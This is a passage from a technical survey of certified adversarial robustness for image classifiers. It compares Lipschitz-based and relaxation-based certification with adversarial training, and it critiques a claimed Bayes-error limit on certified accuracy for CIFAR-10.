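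SortNet, an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at max-norm radius 8/255, at 40.39%. This is higher than the accuracy under attack of every other network in the earlier table except EDAC's. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so SortNet must have higher robust accuracy than those networks on this test set. At radius 2/255, it certifies only 56.94%.

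The Lipschitz constant itself can be wrong. Some methods estimate each layer's constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices and needs no such estimate, but Hu and colleagues train it in 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

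### The cost in robust accuracy

Certified training can also make a network less robust. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with several relaxation-based methods and attacked all the networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method had up to 25 points more error than adversarial training on unaltered images and up to 15 points more under attack. On TinyImageNet, the differences reached 35 and 20 points. But on MNIST with max-norm perturbations, the best certified method had the lower error under attack.

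Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so adversarially trained networks might look more robust than they are. De Bartolomeis and colleagues largely avoided this problem in one experiment by allowing perturbations only along a limited number of random directions, which they could search exhaustively. Certified training still did worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by up to 5 points in robust error.

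In artificial data with two classes on concentric spheres, the disadvantage grew as the perturbation radius increased and as the spheres moved closer together. De Bartolomeis and colleagues trace these effects to unstable units, where relaxations are loosest. A certified loss discourages such units, even where bending the decision boundary requires them.

Newer methods have reduced this loss of accuracy. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, interval training's accuracy under attack is 16 points below that of adversarial training, while AD-CERT's is only 4 points below. At 8/255, AD-CERT's accuracy is 5 points below its teacher's under attack but 20 points below on unaltered images.

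### Label uncertainty as a possible limit

Mao and colleagues compared six networks trained with certified methods for MNIST at radius 0.3. For 452 of the 10,000 test images, the verifier did not certify any of the six networks as robust. If certification failures were independent across networks, almost no images would fail on all six.

One possible reason is that some inputs have no single correct label. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where the distributions of two classes overlap, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that robustness increases the overlap, because a robust classifier must extend each example's label to the whole ball around it. They model this by spreading the probability at every input evenly over its ball, which blurs each class's distribution,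 and prove that this blurring never reduces the Bayes error.

They then count two kinds of unavoidable error. Inputs too close to the boundary between the blurred classes cannot be robust, and elsewhere the most likely label is sometimes wrong. For CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 2/255, these errors limit any classifier's certified accuracy to 67.49%, just above AD-CERT's 65.08%.

The calculation needs the probability density of each class, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimate it by placing a small bump of probability on each image and adding up the bumps. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in so many dimensions the estimated overlap can depend heavily on the width of the bumps.

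A common objection is that images from different classes in real datasets are much farther apart than the size of the perturbations. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This shows that some labels are uncertain, but not that a change of 2/255 turns an image of one class into a plausible image of another, which the extra error from blurring requires.

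The results under attack also count against the limit, which applies to robust accuracy however a network was trained. The network trained on PGD examples keeps 72.41% accuracy under attack at the same radius, so the limit can be right only if the attack missed adversarial examples for about 5% of the test images.

The formula also measures errors on blurred inputs instead of the original ones, so it can count errors that the original inputs don't have. Suppose two classes on a line are 2.5ε apart. A threshold halfway between them is at least 1.25ε from every example, so it is robust at radius ε. Blurring moves the classes to within 0.5ε of each other. Some blurred inputs then lie within ε of blurred inputs from the other class, and the formula counts them as unavoidable errors. A network could therefore exceed 67.49% even if the density estimates were perfect.
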